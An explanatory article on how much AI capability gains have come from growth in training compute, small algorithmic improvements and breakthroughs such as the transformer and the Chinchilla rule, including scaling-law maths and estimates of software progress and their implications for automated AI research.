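# How compute scaling, small improvements and breakthroughs each contribute to AI capability

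## What are the three sources of AI progress, and how do they combine?

Most prominent AI systems today are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called parameters. Language models, which answer questions and write code, get most of their knowledge from pre-training, in which they learn to predict the next word in huge collections of text. They then go through post-training, which includes training to follow instructions and reinforcement learning for reasoning, in which the model is rewarded for reaching good answers.

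AI systems have become more capable for three reasons. Developers have used more computing power to train them. Researchers have found many small improvements in methods and data, each of which gets slightly more capability from the same computing power. Occasionally, a breakthrough has changed what training could achieve. A model usually reflects all three, so comparing their contributions requires a common unit, usually computing power.

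### Compute and error

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) estimated it at about six operations per parameter for every token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. Making the prediction takes two of the six, and correcting the parameters afterwards takes four. A model with 70 billion parameters that reads 1.4 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 70 billion × 1.4 trillion, or 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP.

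What the developer gets for this is a lower loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token. A scaling law is a fitted curve that gives this error as a function of training compute, model size or amount of data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, gives the basic form:

L(C) = L∞ + A × C^(−α)

Here C is training compute and L∞ is a floor on the error, which exists because text is partly unpredictable. The error above the floor shrinks as a power of compute. Researchers estimate A and α from trained models.

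The exponent α tends to be small, so progress along the curve takes a lot of compute. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues measured an α of 0.093 for small language models of modern design in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). At that value, using ten times the compute reduces the error above the floor to 81% of what it was, and halving that error takes about 1,700 times the compute. On their fitted curve, going from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷ FLOP lowers the loss from about 4.7 to 4.2, against a floor of 1.9.

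Kaplan and colleagues found that some of these trends held across more than seven orders of magnitude, which is a large part of why compute became the yardstick. But the trends are empirical fits whose slopes differ between settings, and they aren't guaranteed to continue.

Loss is also only an indirect measure of what users care about. To measure capability more broadly, the research organisation Epoch AI computes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's results on many benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) into a single score. The paper underlying the index, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), relates capability linearly to the logarithm of training compute, so each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points.

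### Turning better methods into compute

Software progress is everything that lowers the training compute needed for a given capability, whether better algorithms or better data. Algorithmic progress is the part that comes from better architectures (the layout of the network), optimisers (the rules for adjusting parameters) and training methods. Many authors call all software progress "algorithmic progress", which Epoch AI considers a misnomer because much of the gain may come from data.

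To put a number on an improvement, researchers ask how much compute it is worth. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, count one algorithm as two times better than another if it reaches the same result with half the compute. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, call the resulting factor the compute-equivalent gain and set out how to calculate it:

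1. Measure the performance of a model trained with compute C by the old method.
2. Measure the performance of a model trained with the same compute C by the new method.
3. Estimate the compute C′ at which the old method would match the new one.
4. Divide C′ by C.

One case Davidson and colleagues examine is chain-of-thought prompting, which means getting a model to write out its reasoning step by step. On two sets of math problems, this raised the score of Google's 62-billion-parameter PaLM model by more than switching to the 540-billion-parameter version did. The larger version had used about nine times as much training compute, so the gain from prompting was equivalent to roughly a ninefold increase in training compute. Davidson and colleagues think this estimate is too high, because the larger PaLM was trained on too little text for its size, which made it a weak comparison.

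Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the compute-equivalent gain over a fixed reference method. If a developer uses ten times as much compute as before and also adopts a method three times as efficient, the result is as good as if the developer had kept the old method and used thirty times as much compute. The calculation below uses Gundlach and colleagues' exponent of 0.093.

| Change | Effective compute | Share of the error above the floor that remains |
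|---|---|---|
| None | 1× | 100% |
| Ten times the compute | 10× | 81% |
| A method three times as efficient | 3× | 90% |
| Both | 30× | 73% |

In both columns, the last row is the product of the two rows before it. On this view, the thirtyfold increase has the same effect whether it came from more compute, one breakthrough or a dozen small improvements.

Epoch AI points out that distillation fits the definition badly. In distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one and can nearly match it with far less compute of its own. This counts as a large efficiency gain, but it doesn't let a developer who already has the larger model surpass it.

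### Where the multiplication fails

The calculation above assumes that the method is three times as efficient at every budget. Such an improvement is called scale-invariant. On a graph of capability against the logarithm of compute, it shifts the whole line sideways without changing its slope. A scale-dependent improvement has a compute-equivalent gain that changes with training compute, and usually grows. If the threefold gain became sixfold at the larger budget, effective compute would rise sixtyfold, but if the gain disappeared, only the tenfold increase from the extra hardware would remain.

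Gundlach and colleagues tested this by training two kinds of network over a range of sizes. The LSTM, the older design, reads text in order and carries a running memory forward. The transformer, which underlies nearly all current language models, can look back at every earlier token directly. To reach a loss 3.4 above the floor, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer. At 2.5 above the floor, it needed 29 times as much. Because the transformer's advantage has no single value, Gundlach and colleagues treat the compute-equivalent gain as a function of compute. Their largest transformers had only 29 million parameters, so anything they infer about frontier systems is a long extrapolation.

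Data on past models also don't settle whether the exponents have changed. Ho and colleagues fitted many statistical models to data on about 230 language models, including versions in which the exponents differed or changed over time. Their preferred version, in which the exponents didn't change, predicted held-out results only slightly better than the alternatives. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* makes the same simplification in its main estimate by treating all software progress as a sideways shift, but acknowledges that some of it may have changed the slope.

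*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) is more critical of the simple product, capability equals algorithms times compute, and treats it as misspecified. This is partly because researchers rarely observe the quality of algorithms directly. They infer it from the growth in capability that compute doesn't explain, much as economists infer productivity from growth that labour and capital don't explain. An improvement that helps only at large scale will then look like steady invention for as long as compute budgets keep rising. To show how far the product could mislead, the paper offers an extreme alternative in which better algorithms raise capability only while there is enough training compute to use them. Beyond that point, a new method adds nothing until compute increases. Measured gains on small transformers show that real methods do better than this limiting case.

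Improvements can also overlap, making their combined gain smaller than the product of their separate gains. Gundlach and colleagues replaced four components of a modern transformer with their older equivalents, first one at a time and then all together. Multiplying the separate effects predicted that the modern version would be 3.55 times as efficient as the old one, but the measured figure was 1.33. Across the whole path from the LSTM to the modern transformer, the predicted gain was 21.7 times and the measured gain was 7.9 times.

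They explain the shortfall with an analogy to cars. A Model T engine in an otherwise modern car may run worse than it did in a Model T, because the other parts don't fit it. Judging progress in engines by this test would exaggerate it, and the same test would exaggerate progress in gearboxes and brakes. The size of the overlap for the four components is uncertain, since the fitted curves give 1.33 and another way of reading the training curves gives 2.7. On either reading, the combined gain is smaller than the product of the separate gains. Davidson and colleagues had expected something similar for techniques applied after training, but didn't have the data to check. So two methods that each triple efficiency when tested separately may well raise it less than ninefold together.

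### What people mean by a breakthrough

The word "breakthrough" covers at least three things: a very large compute-equivalent gain, a steeper scaling curve, and a capability that the old method did not reach at any feasible scale.

Chinchilla, a language model from DeepMind, is a familiar example of a shift in the curve. Kaplan and colleagues had earlier recommended putting most of any extra compute into a bigger model, so that ten times the budget would go to 5.5 times the parameters but only 1.8 times the text. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained over 400 models and concluded that parameters and text should grow in equal proportion. They tested this rule by training Chinchilla with the same compute budget as Gopher, an existing DeepMind model. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla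 had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, and it beat Gopher across a large range of tests.

Ho and colleagues estimate that, for large models of the period, using the new rule was equivalent to having two to four times as much compute. That gain is modest for a reputed breakthrough, though Gundlach and colleagues calculate that it keeps growing at larger compute budgets rather than staying constant. Developers could get this gain without using more compute, by dividing the same budget differently.

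The transformer is the standard example of a steeper curve. In experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, its exponent was 0.093, compared with 0.067 for the LSTM, so each multiplication of compute cut its error more than the LSTM's and the gap kept widening. Kaplan and colleagues had already seen a likely reason. Their LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of a passage as well as transformers did but fell behind on later ones, where good predictions depend on more of the preceding text. An idea like this can look unremarkable in a small experiment, and it becomes valuable only if someone is willing to pay for a large one.

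The framework works least well for new capabilities. A model that has only been pre-trained continues text, so it may answer a question with more questions. InstructGPT, which OpenAI released in 2022, learned to do what users ask, first from human demonstrations and then from human ratings of its answers. This took about 0.3% as much compute as the original training. Davidson and colleagues put its compute-equivalent gain at more than 3,900 for following instructions, but found no gain on many other language benchmarks. They warn that the first figure overstates the method's benefit, because the training targeted the same human preferences that the test measured. They add that a huge ratio can mean that more compute does little for the task. If the old method can't do the task, the ratio has no meaning.

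The gain from tool use can sometimes be expressed as a multiple of training compute. Toolformer, a small model that learned to call a calculator, a search engine and a few other programs, outperformed on arithmetic and factual questions a model with twenty times its training compute. Another system from the same period connected a language model to laboratory hardware and synthesised chemicals. No amount of pre-training lets a language model operate a robot arm on its own, and Davidson and colleagues give no figure for systems like this.

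Models that reason at length before answering fall somewhere in between. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that moving to reasoning models was equivalent to using about ten times the pre-training compute. But these models also cost much more to run, which a measure of training efficiency doesn't include.

### Why the mix matters for self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that produces better AI systems, which then do that research better. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes a loop in which AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce as they become better and faster at the work, and the larger workforce then builds systems that enlarge it again. Technology has long had feedback of this sort, as when better chips run the software that designs the next chips. Feedback strong enough to sustain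 itself would be new. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) says the change from ordinary acceleration to self-amplification happens when the feedback passes a threshold strength, which need not coincide with any particular level of intelligence. If progress accelerated in this way while computing hardware stayed roughly fixed, the result would be a software intelligence explosion.

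How likely that is depends heavily on which of the three sources has been driving progress. Compute is the easiest to project. Training budgets of notable models have grown by a factor of about 4.1 a year, according to an estimate that Gundlach and colleagues use, and forecasters can extend that trend using investment plans and chip production. Progress from new ideas can't be projected this way. Gundlach and colleagues read the history of language models as "punctuated", with long stretches of refinement between rare changes of architecture. Their account rests mostly on two events, the arrival of the transformer and the Chinchilla rule, which give very little basis for predicting when a third will come.

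If hardware is held fixed, the factor of ten in the earlier example disappears and only the factor of three remains. If that factor of three came from many small, scale-invariant improvements, automated researchers could keep looking for more. Gains that appear only at larger compute budgets would be much harder to achieve without new chips. If further progress requires a breakthrough, the pace depends on whether a larger or faster research workforce finds such ideas sooner.

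## How much of past progress came from compute, and how much from better software?

By most estimates, better software cuts the training compute needed for a given capability several-fold each year. Training compute has grown about as fast, so neither source has clearly contributed more over the long run. However, central estimates of the yearly software gain range from about 3 to 20 times, and Epoch AI notes that their error bars extend from 1.1 to 300 times.

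Researchers try to separate the effects of compute and better software statistically, using the release dates, training compute and scores of past models. They rely on statistics because they can't rerun the history of AI with one source of progress removed.

### Following the compute needed for a fixed score

One way to separate the contributions of compute and software is to hold capability constant. A researcher picks a score that an early model reached, finds later models that reached it with less compute, and calculates how quickly the required compute fell.

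*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) tracks how the compute needed to reach a fixed accuracy in image recognition fell as software improved. The target was the accuracy of AlexNet, the 2012 network that started the modern wave of interest in neural networks. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, AlexNet's top five guesses included the right label 79.1% of the time. Hernandez and Brown took public versions of later networks, mostly kept the recommended settings, and counted the operations each one needed to match AlexNet. By 2019, a network called EfficientNet could do it with 44 times less compute, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. Over the same period, chips improving at the original rate of Moore's law, a doubling every two years, would have become 11 times as efficient.

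Most of the gain came from faster learning. EfficientNet needed 22 times fewer passes through the training images than AlexNet, and each pass took half as many operations. But the total depends on fairly arbitrary choices. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes, and if its developers had stopped there, the measured gain would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold. A smoother schedule for the learning rate (how far each update moves the parameters) often raised the newer networks' measured efficiency by two to four times without meaningfully changing their final accuracy.

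Software efficiency also improves at different rates for different tasks. Hernandez and Brown found that in machine translation, a 2017 transformer needed 61 times less compute to match a system from three years earlier.

The choice of target is a bigger problem. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) shows that the estimated pace of software progress can vary about tenfold depending on whether the target is an easy score or a hard one. Early models could have reached an easy score with a bit more compute, so software looks unimportant. If reaching a hard score might have taken an early model an enormous amount of compute, software seems to explain nearly all of the progress.

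This method also only measures progress after some model has reached the score, so it leaves out the ideas that made AlexNet possible. Hernandez and Brown therefore think that 44-fold may be a large underestimate. They guess, for example, that enlarging DQN, an older game-playing system, to match DeepMind's AlphaGo at Go could easily have taken 1,000 times as much compute as AlphaGo used, or more.

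For language models, the data are sparse enough to produce some implausible estimates. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* sorted models into narrow bands of capability and tracked the lowest training compute in each band. The yearly reductions ranged from 2-fold to 400-fold. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, the compute needed for the same performance would fall more than 200-million-fold in a year.

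### Fitting a scaling law with a time term

The alternative is to use every model at once, including those that never reached the same score. Ho and colleagues started from the scaling law that Hoffmann and colleagues had fitted for Chinchilla:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

Here L is the loss, E is its floor, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Ho and colleagues then replaced N and D with "effective" quantities that grow over time:

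N_eff = N × exp(a × (year − start year))

D_eff = D × exp(b × (year − start year))

If later models have a lower loss than their size and data would predict, the fit gives a positive a or b. Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so the rates a and b add together, and the compute needed to reach a given loss halves every ln 2 / (a + b) years.

Ho and colleagues fitted this model to over 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023. In their preferred version, the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), equivalent to an efficiency gain of about 2.7-fold per year. When they pooled the ten versions that best predicted held-out results, the median halving time was 7.8 months and the interval widened to 1.5 to 17.6 months. Erdil and Besiroglu had earlier fitted a similar model to about a hundred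 image classifiers and found a halving time of nine months. Their interval of 4 to 25 months includes Hernandez and Brown's estimate of 16 months.

The main weakness of estimates that separate the contributions of compute and software is that the two improved together. If every new model is both larger and better designed than the one before, many different splits between compute and software will fit the data about equally well.

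### Dividing the credit

Ho and colleagues extrapolate their estimated rate of software progress and calculate that the gains between 2014 and 2023 were equivalent to about 22,000 times more compute. Training compute itself grew about a millionfold, so effective compute, the product of the two, grew about 22 billion-fold.

Because the gains from compute and software multiply, it is natural to compare their logarithms. Compute's millionfold increase is 6 powers of ten and software's 22,000-fold increase is 4.3, so compute accounts for 58% of the total and software for 42%. Even a tenfold error in the compute figure wouldn't change the split much. If compute had actually grown ten-millionfold, the shares would be 62% and 38%.

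These are shares of effective compute, but each factor's share of the fall in error depends on which change comes first. The table below uses the same two increases and the exponent of 0.093 that Gundlach and colleagues measured for modern transformers.

| Order of the changes | Compute's share of the error reduction | Software's share |
|---|---|---|
| Compute first, then software | 81% | 19% |
| Software first, then compute | 32% | 68% |
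| Average of the two orders | 57% | 43% |

The extra compute alone cuts the error above the floor to 28% of its original level, and better software then cuts it to 11%. If software is counted first, it cuts the error to 39%, and compute then brings it down to 11%. Whichever factor is counted first gets more of the credit because there is more error left to remove.

The average in the last row is the Shapley value, which is used in cooperative game theory to divide a joint result among contributors. Each factor's share is the amount it adds, averaged over every order in which the factors could be added. With three factors, there are six orders.

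Erdil and Besiroglu used this method for image classification. Epoch AI summarises the result as roughly 45% of the progress coming from compute, 45% from better algorithms and 10% from more data. These figures are rounded averages, and the split varies widely between comparisons. Algorithms account for 71% of the improvement from AlexNet to ResNeXt-101, a later network, but only 25% of the improvement from ResNeXt-101 to BiT-L, which came later still.

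For language models, Ho and colleagues attribute 60–95% of the gains to scaling, meaning larger models and more training text, and 5–40% to algorithms. The algorithms share includes gains from better training text, because the method can't separate these from gains from using the text better. Scaling accounted for 59% of the gains between a recurrent network from 2012 and an LSTM from 2016, and 95% between an early transformer from 2018 and GPT-2 a year later.

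That doesn't mean software progress slowed. Ho and colleagues tested for a slowdown after various dates and found, if anything, a slight acceleration after the transformer arrived. They think the more likely explanation is that developers began to increase compute much faster.

### Newer estimates

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tries to get around the problem that compute and software rise together. It uses families of models, such as Meta's Llama 2, whose members differ in size but share the same methods and data. Within a family, any difference in capability should come from compute. The calculation has three steps:

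1. Estimate k, the gain in capability for each unit of log compute, from the models within each family.
2. Use k to subtract the effect of compute from the capability of every frontier model.
3. Measure how fast the remainder rises each year, and divide by k to convert it into compute.

The average k was 0.168 and the remainder rose by 0.297 a year, so the yearly gain is exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6 times. The result is very sensitive to k. Using the k from the Llama 2 models gives 4 times a year, while using the k from the Llama 3.1 models gives 20. Estimating k from all models together, instead of within families, gives between 2.7 and 3.5 times. The main estimate leaves out distilled models, but including them only lowers the result from 6 times to 5.

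Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, measure capability by time horizon instead. METR, a research organisation, defines this as the length of task, in human working time, that an AI agent completes in half of its attempts. They also compared models within families and estimated about 3.5 times a year.

Aaron Scher, working for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2025, produced the highest of the main estimates. He tracked how much compute was needed to reach fixed levels of capability. According to Epoch AI, his median result was that this amount fell 16-fold a year, and his overall guess was 20-fold.

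The table compares these. The last column shows software's share of the growth in effective compute, measured on a log scale and assuming that training compute grows by a factor of 4.1 each year, as in the previous section.

| Estimate | Yearly software gain | Range | Software's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 3× | 1.5× to 64× | 44% |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3.5× | 2× to 40× | 47% |
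| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6× | 1× to 50× | 56% |
| Epoch AI's best guess | 10× | 2× to 50× | 62% |
| Scher | 20× | 2× to 200× | 68% |

Epoch AI's guess comes from a newsletter by someone who co-wrote two of the other estimates, and is meant to include post-training. He adds that it might change from day to day. The ranges aren't strictly comparable, since the last two are 80% intervals and the others are 95% intervals. The range for Ho and colleagues comes from a later calculation with updated data. But the ranges overlap almost completely, and nearly all of them allow for either compute or software having contributed more.

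A larger study appears to reach a much firmer conclusion. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) collected 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They related each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, to its training compute, release period and developer. This let them separate progress shared across the field from the advantages of particular companies, the "secret sauce" of the title. They treated any variation these three factors didn't explain as specific to the model.

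Between the first period, which ended in September 2023, and the last, which began in July 2024, shared progress had the same effect as using 7.5 times as much compute. This is about 3.5 times a year, measured between the midpoints of the two periods, which is close to the lower estimates in the table. But the yearly rate may not have been constant, because the estimated coefficients place all of the shared gain before mid-2024.

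Differences in compute efficiency between developers were larger than the gain they shared. Microsoft's models used compute about 60 times as efficiently as those of small developers, while DeepSeek's used it only 2.3 times as efficiently. Even within a company, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th.

At the frontier, however, Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of performance to compute. They compare the best model in their first period, Llama 2 70B, with the best in their last, GPT-4.5. GPT-4.5 scored 85%, up from Llama's 30%, and used nearly 5,000 times as much training compute. By their calculation, the extra compute alone would have produced more than the whole improvement. Shared progress and OpenAI's own advantage added a little, but GPT-4.5's inefficiency compared with OpenAI's other models offset some of the gain.

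This result depends heavily on the choice of endpoints. On a logarithmic scale, a 5,000-fold increase will outweigh a 7.5-fold one in almost any accounting. OpenAI released GPT-4, a more capable model than Llama 2 70B, in March 2023, and a comparison starting with GPT-4 would almost certainly show a much smaller rise in compute. The figure for GPT-4.5 is also an outside estimate, because OpenAI hasn't published it. Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without such estimates, and compute remained the largest source of frontier gains.

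Compute mattered most for building the best model, but better software let developers match older models with far less compute. Among major developers, the compute needed to reach a modest score of 15% on MMLU-Pro fell 50-fold, with shared progress and company-specific methods contributing about equally.

### How well the estimates hold up

Parker Whitfill has raised perhaps the most damaging objection to the time-term method. Ho and colleagues assume that software quality depends only on the date, so that all laboratories have equally good methods at any given time. But better-funded laboratories tend to have both more compute and better methods, so the fit can't separate the two effects on their models' performance.

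This could bias the result in either direction. If the largest models also use the best methods, the fit overstates the effect of compute and understates software progress. The reverse happens if small developers are unusually efficient. According to Epoch AI's newsletter, Whitfill argues that software progress could be as much as nine times slower than the published rate. If that factor applies to the exponential rate, a gain of 3 times a year would become about 13% a year. The newsletter's author, who was also the lead author of the criticised paper, calls this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

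Comparing models within a family largely avoids the problem, at least when estimating the effect of compute, and still gives severalfold gains each year. Mertens and colleagues avoid part of the problem by estimating a separate advantage for each developer, although they assume this advantage stays constant over time.

The family comparisons also have a weakness. Whitfill and colleagues point out that Meta trained all sizes of Llama 3 on the same amount of text, contrary to the Chinchilla rule, so extra compute within the family improves the models less than it normally would. When they corrected for this, a single slope fitted all their models better. Meta's training choice may also help explain why *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gets such a high estimate of software progress from the Llama 3.1 family, a result the paper describes as suspicious and leaves unexplained. If extra compute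 appears to do little, the calculation attributes more of the improvement to software.

Post-training is a large gap in all of these studies. Ho and colleagues exclude it by design. The newer estimates include some of its benefits, because post-training raises benchmark scores, but developers publish too little about the compute they use for it for anyone to calculate a reliable trend. Mertens and colleagues left out reasoning models for a similar reason. When they added ten of them back, frontier progress depended somewhat less on scale, though compute still contributed the most. For post-training alone, Epoch AI cites only one yearly rate, an informal and unexplained figure of 3 times from Anthropic.

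Developers may also tune their models to popular benchmarks, which would make software progress look faster than it is. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tested for this by comparing 9 recent benchmarks on which major developers had published scores with 10 on which they hadn't. Models appeared more capable on the first group by about two months of progress, but random divisions of the benchmarks often produced gaps of similar size. This is mildly reassuring, but a published score is only a rough sign of tuning, and developers could have made models better at tests in general without improving them as much at real work. Epoch AI thinks tuning should make people slightly more sceptical of estimates that show fast software progress.

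One direct comparison supports at least the lower end of the range. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, used about as much training compute as GPT-3 did in 2020 and does substantially better on MMLU, the predecessor of MMLU-Pro. Epoch AI calculates a software gain of 2 to 5 times a year, based on how scores rose with compute among earlier GPT models.

None of these studies can show what would have happened with less compute. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points out that scale-dependent improvements would have brought much smaller gains without the growth in compute. Researchers also need compute to test their ideas for better methods. Whitfill and colleagues model this by assuming that compute for experiments is the only input to algorithmic progress. In their model, the long-run rate of algorithmic progress is proportional to the growth rate of that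 compute.

On that assumption, part of the progress that the accounting attributes to software is an indirect effect of compute. Whitfill and colleagues call the assumption contestable and adopted it partly because it simplifies the mathematics. They also can't confirm it from their data, since compute and research staff may well have grown together. Even so, the possibility that it holds is a good reason not to read a 44% share for software as a prediction that 44% of progress would continue if compute stopped growing.

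### Was the growth in compute due to money or better chips?

Training compute can rise because developers spend more or because each dollar buys more operations. Hernandez and Brown separated these two causes for the early years of deep learning. The compute used in the largest training runs grew about 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018. At the original rate of Moore's law, chips would have become about 8 times as efficient in those six years. Higher spending and running more chips in parallel would account for the remaining factor of nearly 40,000.

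Most of the growth in training compute appears to come from higher spending. If a dollar buys about 30% more operations each year, spending on training must grow about 3.2 times a year for training compute to grow 4.1 times a year. Spending then accounts for 81% of the growth on a logarithmic scale. Even if the number of operations per dollar doubled every two years, as in the original Moore's law, spending would account for 75%.

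Adding software gives a three-way split of the yearly growth in effective compute, again assuming a 30% improvement in operations per dollar:

| Yearly software gain | Spending | Better chips | Software |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 46% | 10% | 44% |
| 10× | 31% | 7% | 62% |

Better chips contribute the least in both rows. Spending and software are harder to separate than the table suggests, because a larger budget only helps if researchers know how to use it. Hernandez and Brown note that the size of a training run depends both on how many chips a developer can afford and on how many can work productively on one model, which is a scientific problem. Training costs also depend on more than chip prices. In a public competition called DawnBench, entrants cut the cost of training an image classifier to a set accuracy from $2,323 to $12.60, a 184-fold reduction that combined better algorithms with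 better chips, cheaper cloud computing and fuller use of the hardware.

Money also pays for research. Private investment in AI startups rose from $7 billion in 2012 to $40 billion in 2018, and Hernandez and Brown think such growth was probably important for sustaining the rate of algorithmic progress they measured.

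## Were the algorithmic gains many small improvements or a few large ones?

Between 2012 and 2023, language models seem to have gained most of their training efficiency from very few changes. The main evidence comes from Gundlach and colleagues, who trace 88% of the gain they can explain (on a logarithmic scale) to two changes: the switch from LSTMs to transformers, and the Chinchilla rule for dividing compute between parameters and text. If they are right, the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues inferred reflects a few important inventions that became more valuable as compute budgets grew, rather than a steady supply of new ones.

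However, this evidence comes from tiny models, and people who build large ones describe a much longer list of useful improvements.

### Testing the small improvements

Gundlach and colleagues started with a transformer of 3.6 million parameters. They replaced one component at a time with an alternative, usually an older one, and measured how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3. They tried several learning rates for each version, so that a poorly chosen rate wouldn't make a component look worse than it was.

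| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Normalising (rescaling) the numbers before each layer's main step, instead of after it | 1.87× |
| The Adam optimiser instead of the older SGD | 1.67× |
| Rotary position encoding, a newer way to represent word order | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU, a newer activation function | 1.17× |
| A simpler formula for normalising | 1.09× |
| Newer learning-rate schedules | under 1.05× |

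None of these gains reaches a factor of two. Gundlach and colleagues also found that papers proposing an improvement tend to report much larger gains than later papers that test the same improvement alongside others. Adding up the published claims would therefore exaggerate what small improvements contributed.

Because the measured gains overlap, as described earlier, four of the newer components together gave only a 1.33-fold gain. Going from the LSTM to the modern transformer gave a 7.9-fold gain. Dividing 7.9 by 1.33 leaves a factor of about 6 for the original transformer, so the one large change seems at first to account for most of the gain, even in tiny models.

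But the other way of reading the training curves gives a factor of 2.7 for the four components and 5.9 for the whole path, which leaves 2.2 for the original transformer, so the small improvements contributed slightly more than the large one. The case for a few large changes therefore depends on what happens as models grow.

### The gains at 2023 budgets

Gundlach and colleagues extended their fitted curves to the compute budgets of leading models in 2023 and added estimates for changes they hadn't tested. The last column gives each gain's share of the total on a logarithmic scale.

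| Change | Gain at 2023 budgets | Share |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7× | 16% |
| Scale-invariant improvements | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | 3,360× | 100% |

The 2.6 in the third row is roughly the 1.33 from the four components multiplied by 2 for mixture-of-experts models. These models contain many sub-networks, called experts, and use only a few for each token. Gundlach and colleagues took the factor of 2 from other papers because such models are hard to test at small sizes.

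Only the first change is large. The Chinchilla rule contributed about as much as the scale-invariant improvements combined, and it counts as a major change mainly because its value grows with compute.

The total is also about 6.5 times smaller than Ho and colleagues' 22,000. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better data, better tokenizers (the programs that split text into tokens) and a long tail of untested improvements could explain the difference. Even if small improvements explained all of it, the two major changes would still account for 72% of the 22,000-fold gain on a logarithmic scale.

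The total was 6,930 in the first version of the study, and the abstract by Gundlach and colleagues on the website of the machine-learning conference ICML still gives that figure. The revision halved the total, but the two major changes still account for nearly the same share of it, which was 89% in the first version.

Forethought used the first version's figures to show how much of the gain depended on growing compute budgets. Leading models gained 21,400-fold over LSTMs between 2017 and 2025. If compute budgets had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, the gain would have been 155-fold, still nearly all from the transformer.

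### Why a steeper curve gives a growing gain

The 352-fold gain follows from a small difference between two exponents. Let a be the exponent of the old method and b the exponent of the new one. The errors above the floor are then:

Old method: A × C_old^(−a)

New method: B × C_new^(−b)

The compute-equivalent gain compares the budgets at which these errors are equal. Setting them equal and solving for the new method's budget gives:

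C_new = k × C_old^(a/b)

Here k is a constant that depends on A, B and b. The gain is the old budget divided by the new one:

C_old / C_new = (1/k) × C_old^(1 − a/b)

If the exponents are equal, the power is zero and the gain is the same at every budget. If b is larger than a, the gain keeps growing with budget as long as both curves hold.

If a is 0.07 and b is 0.093, which are close to the measured values for LSTMs and modern transformers, the power is about 0.25. Each tenfold increase in the old method's budget then multiplies the gain by about 1.8.

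Developers usually know the new model's compute budget, but not the budget an obsolete method would have needed to match it. As a function of the new model's budget, the gain grows with a power of b/a − 1, or about 0.33, so each tenfold increase in budget multiplies the gain by about 2.1. At that rate, a sixfold advantage at 10¹⁵ FLOP grows to about 1,200-fold at 10²² FLOP, roughly the budget of a leading model in 2023. This is close to the product of the first two rows in the table above, and the only invention it requires after the transformer is training it on the right amount of text.

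### The Chinchilla correction

Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most extra compute into larger models. Later researchers traced this mistake to Kaplan's team using small models, leaving some parameters out of the count, and using a fixed warm-up period at the start of training.

Gundlach and colleagues calculated the cost of this mistake without training any models. They assumed that the law Hoffmann and colleagues fitted for Chinchilla is correct:

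L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

Under Kaplan's rule, the number of parameters N grows as C^0.73 and the number of training tokens D grows as C^0.27. Putting these into the law gives the loss that a developer following Kaplan would reach. The gain is the developer's compute divided by the smallest amount that could have reached the same loss. Their formula gives these values:

| Training compute | Gain from switching to the best split |
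|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ FLOP | 2.6× |
| 10¹⁹ FLOP | 1.0× |
| 10²² FLOP | 3.4× |
| 10²³ FLOP | 7.3× |

At 10¹⁹ FLOP, Kaplan's rule gives almost the best possible split between model size and training text, but with more compute it allots too little text. With 10²³ FLOP, a developer following the rule would train a model of about 220 billion parameters on 75 billion tokens. Under the fitted law, the best split is about 15 billion parameters and 1.1 trillion tokens.

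Byrnes (2026) points out in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that the mistake in the rule cost little until training runs became very large, and that finding it meant paying for many large runs. This may explain why nobody corrected the rule until 2022.

### The measured rate depends on the starting point

When gains grow with compute, the rate of algorithmic progress depends on which older method is used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of mixture-of-experts transformers that use the same method but more compute each year. Compared with LSTMs, their efficiency appears to grow by 63% a year. Compared with dense transformers, which use all their parameters for every token, they are twice as efficient every year, so the growth rate is zero.

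Both figures are correct, but neither reflects a new invention during the period. So rapid progress measured against a method from 2012 doesn't guarantee any improvement over today's methods.

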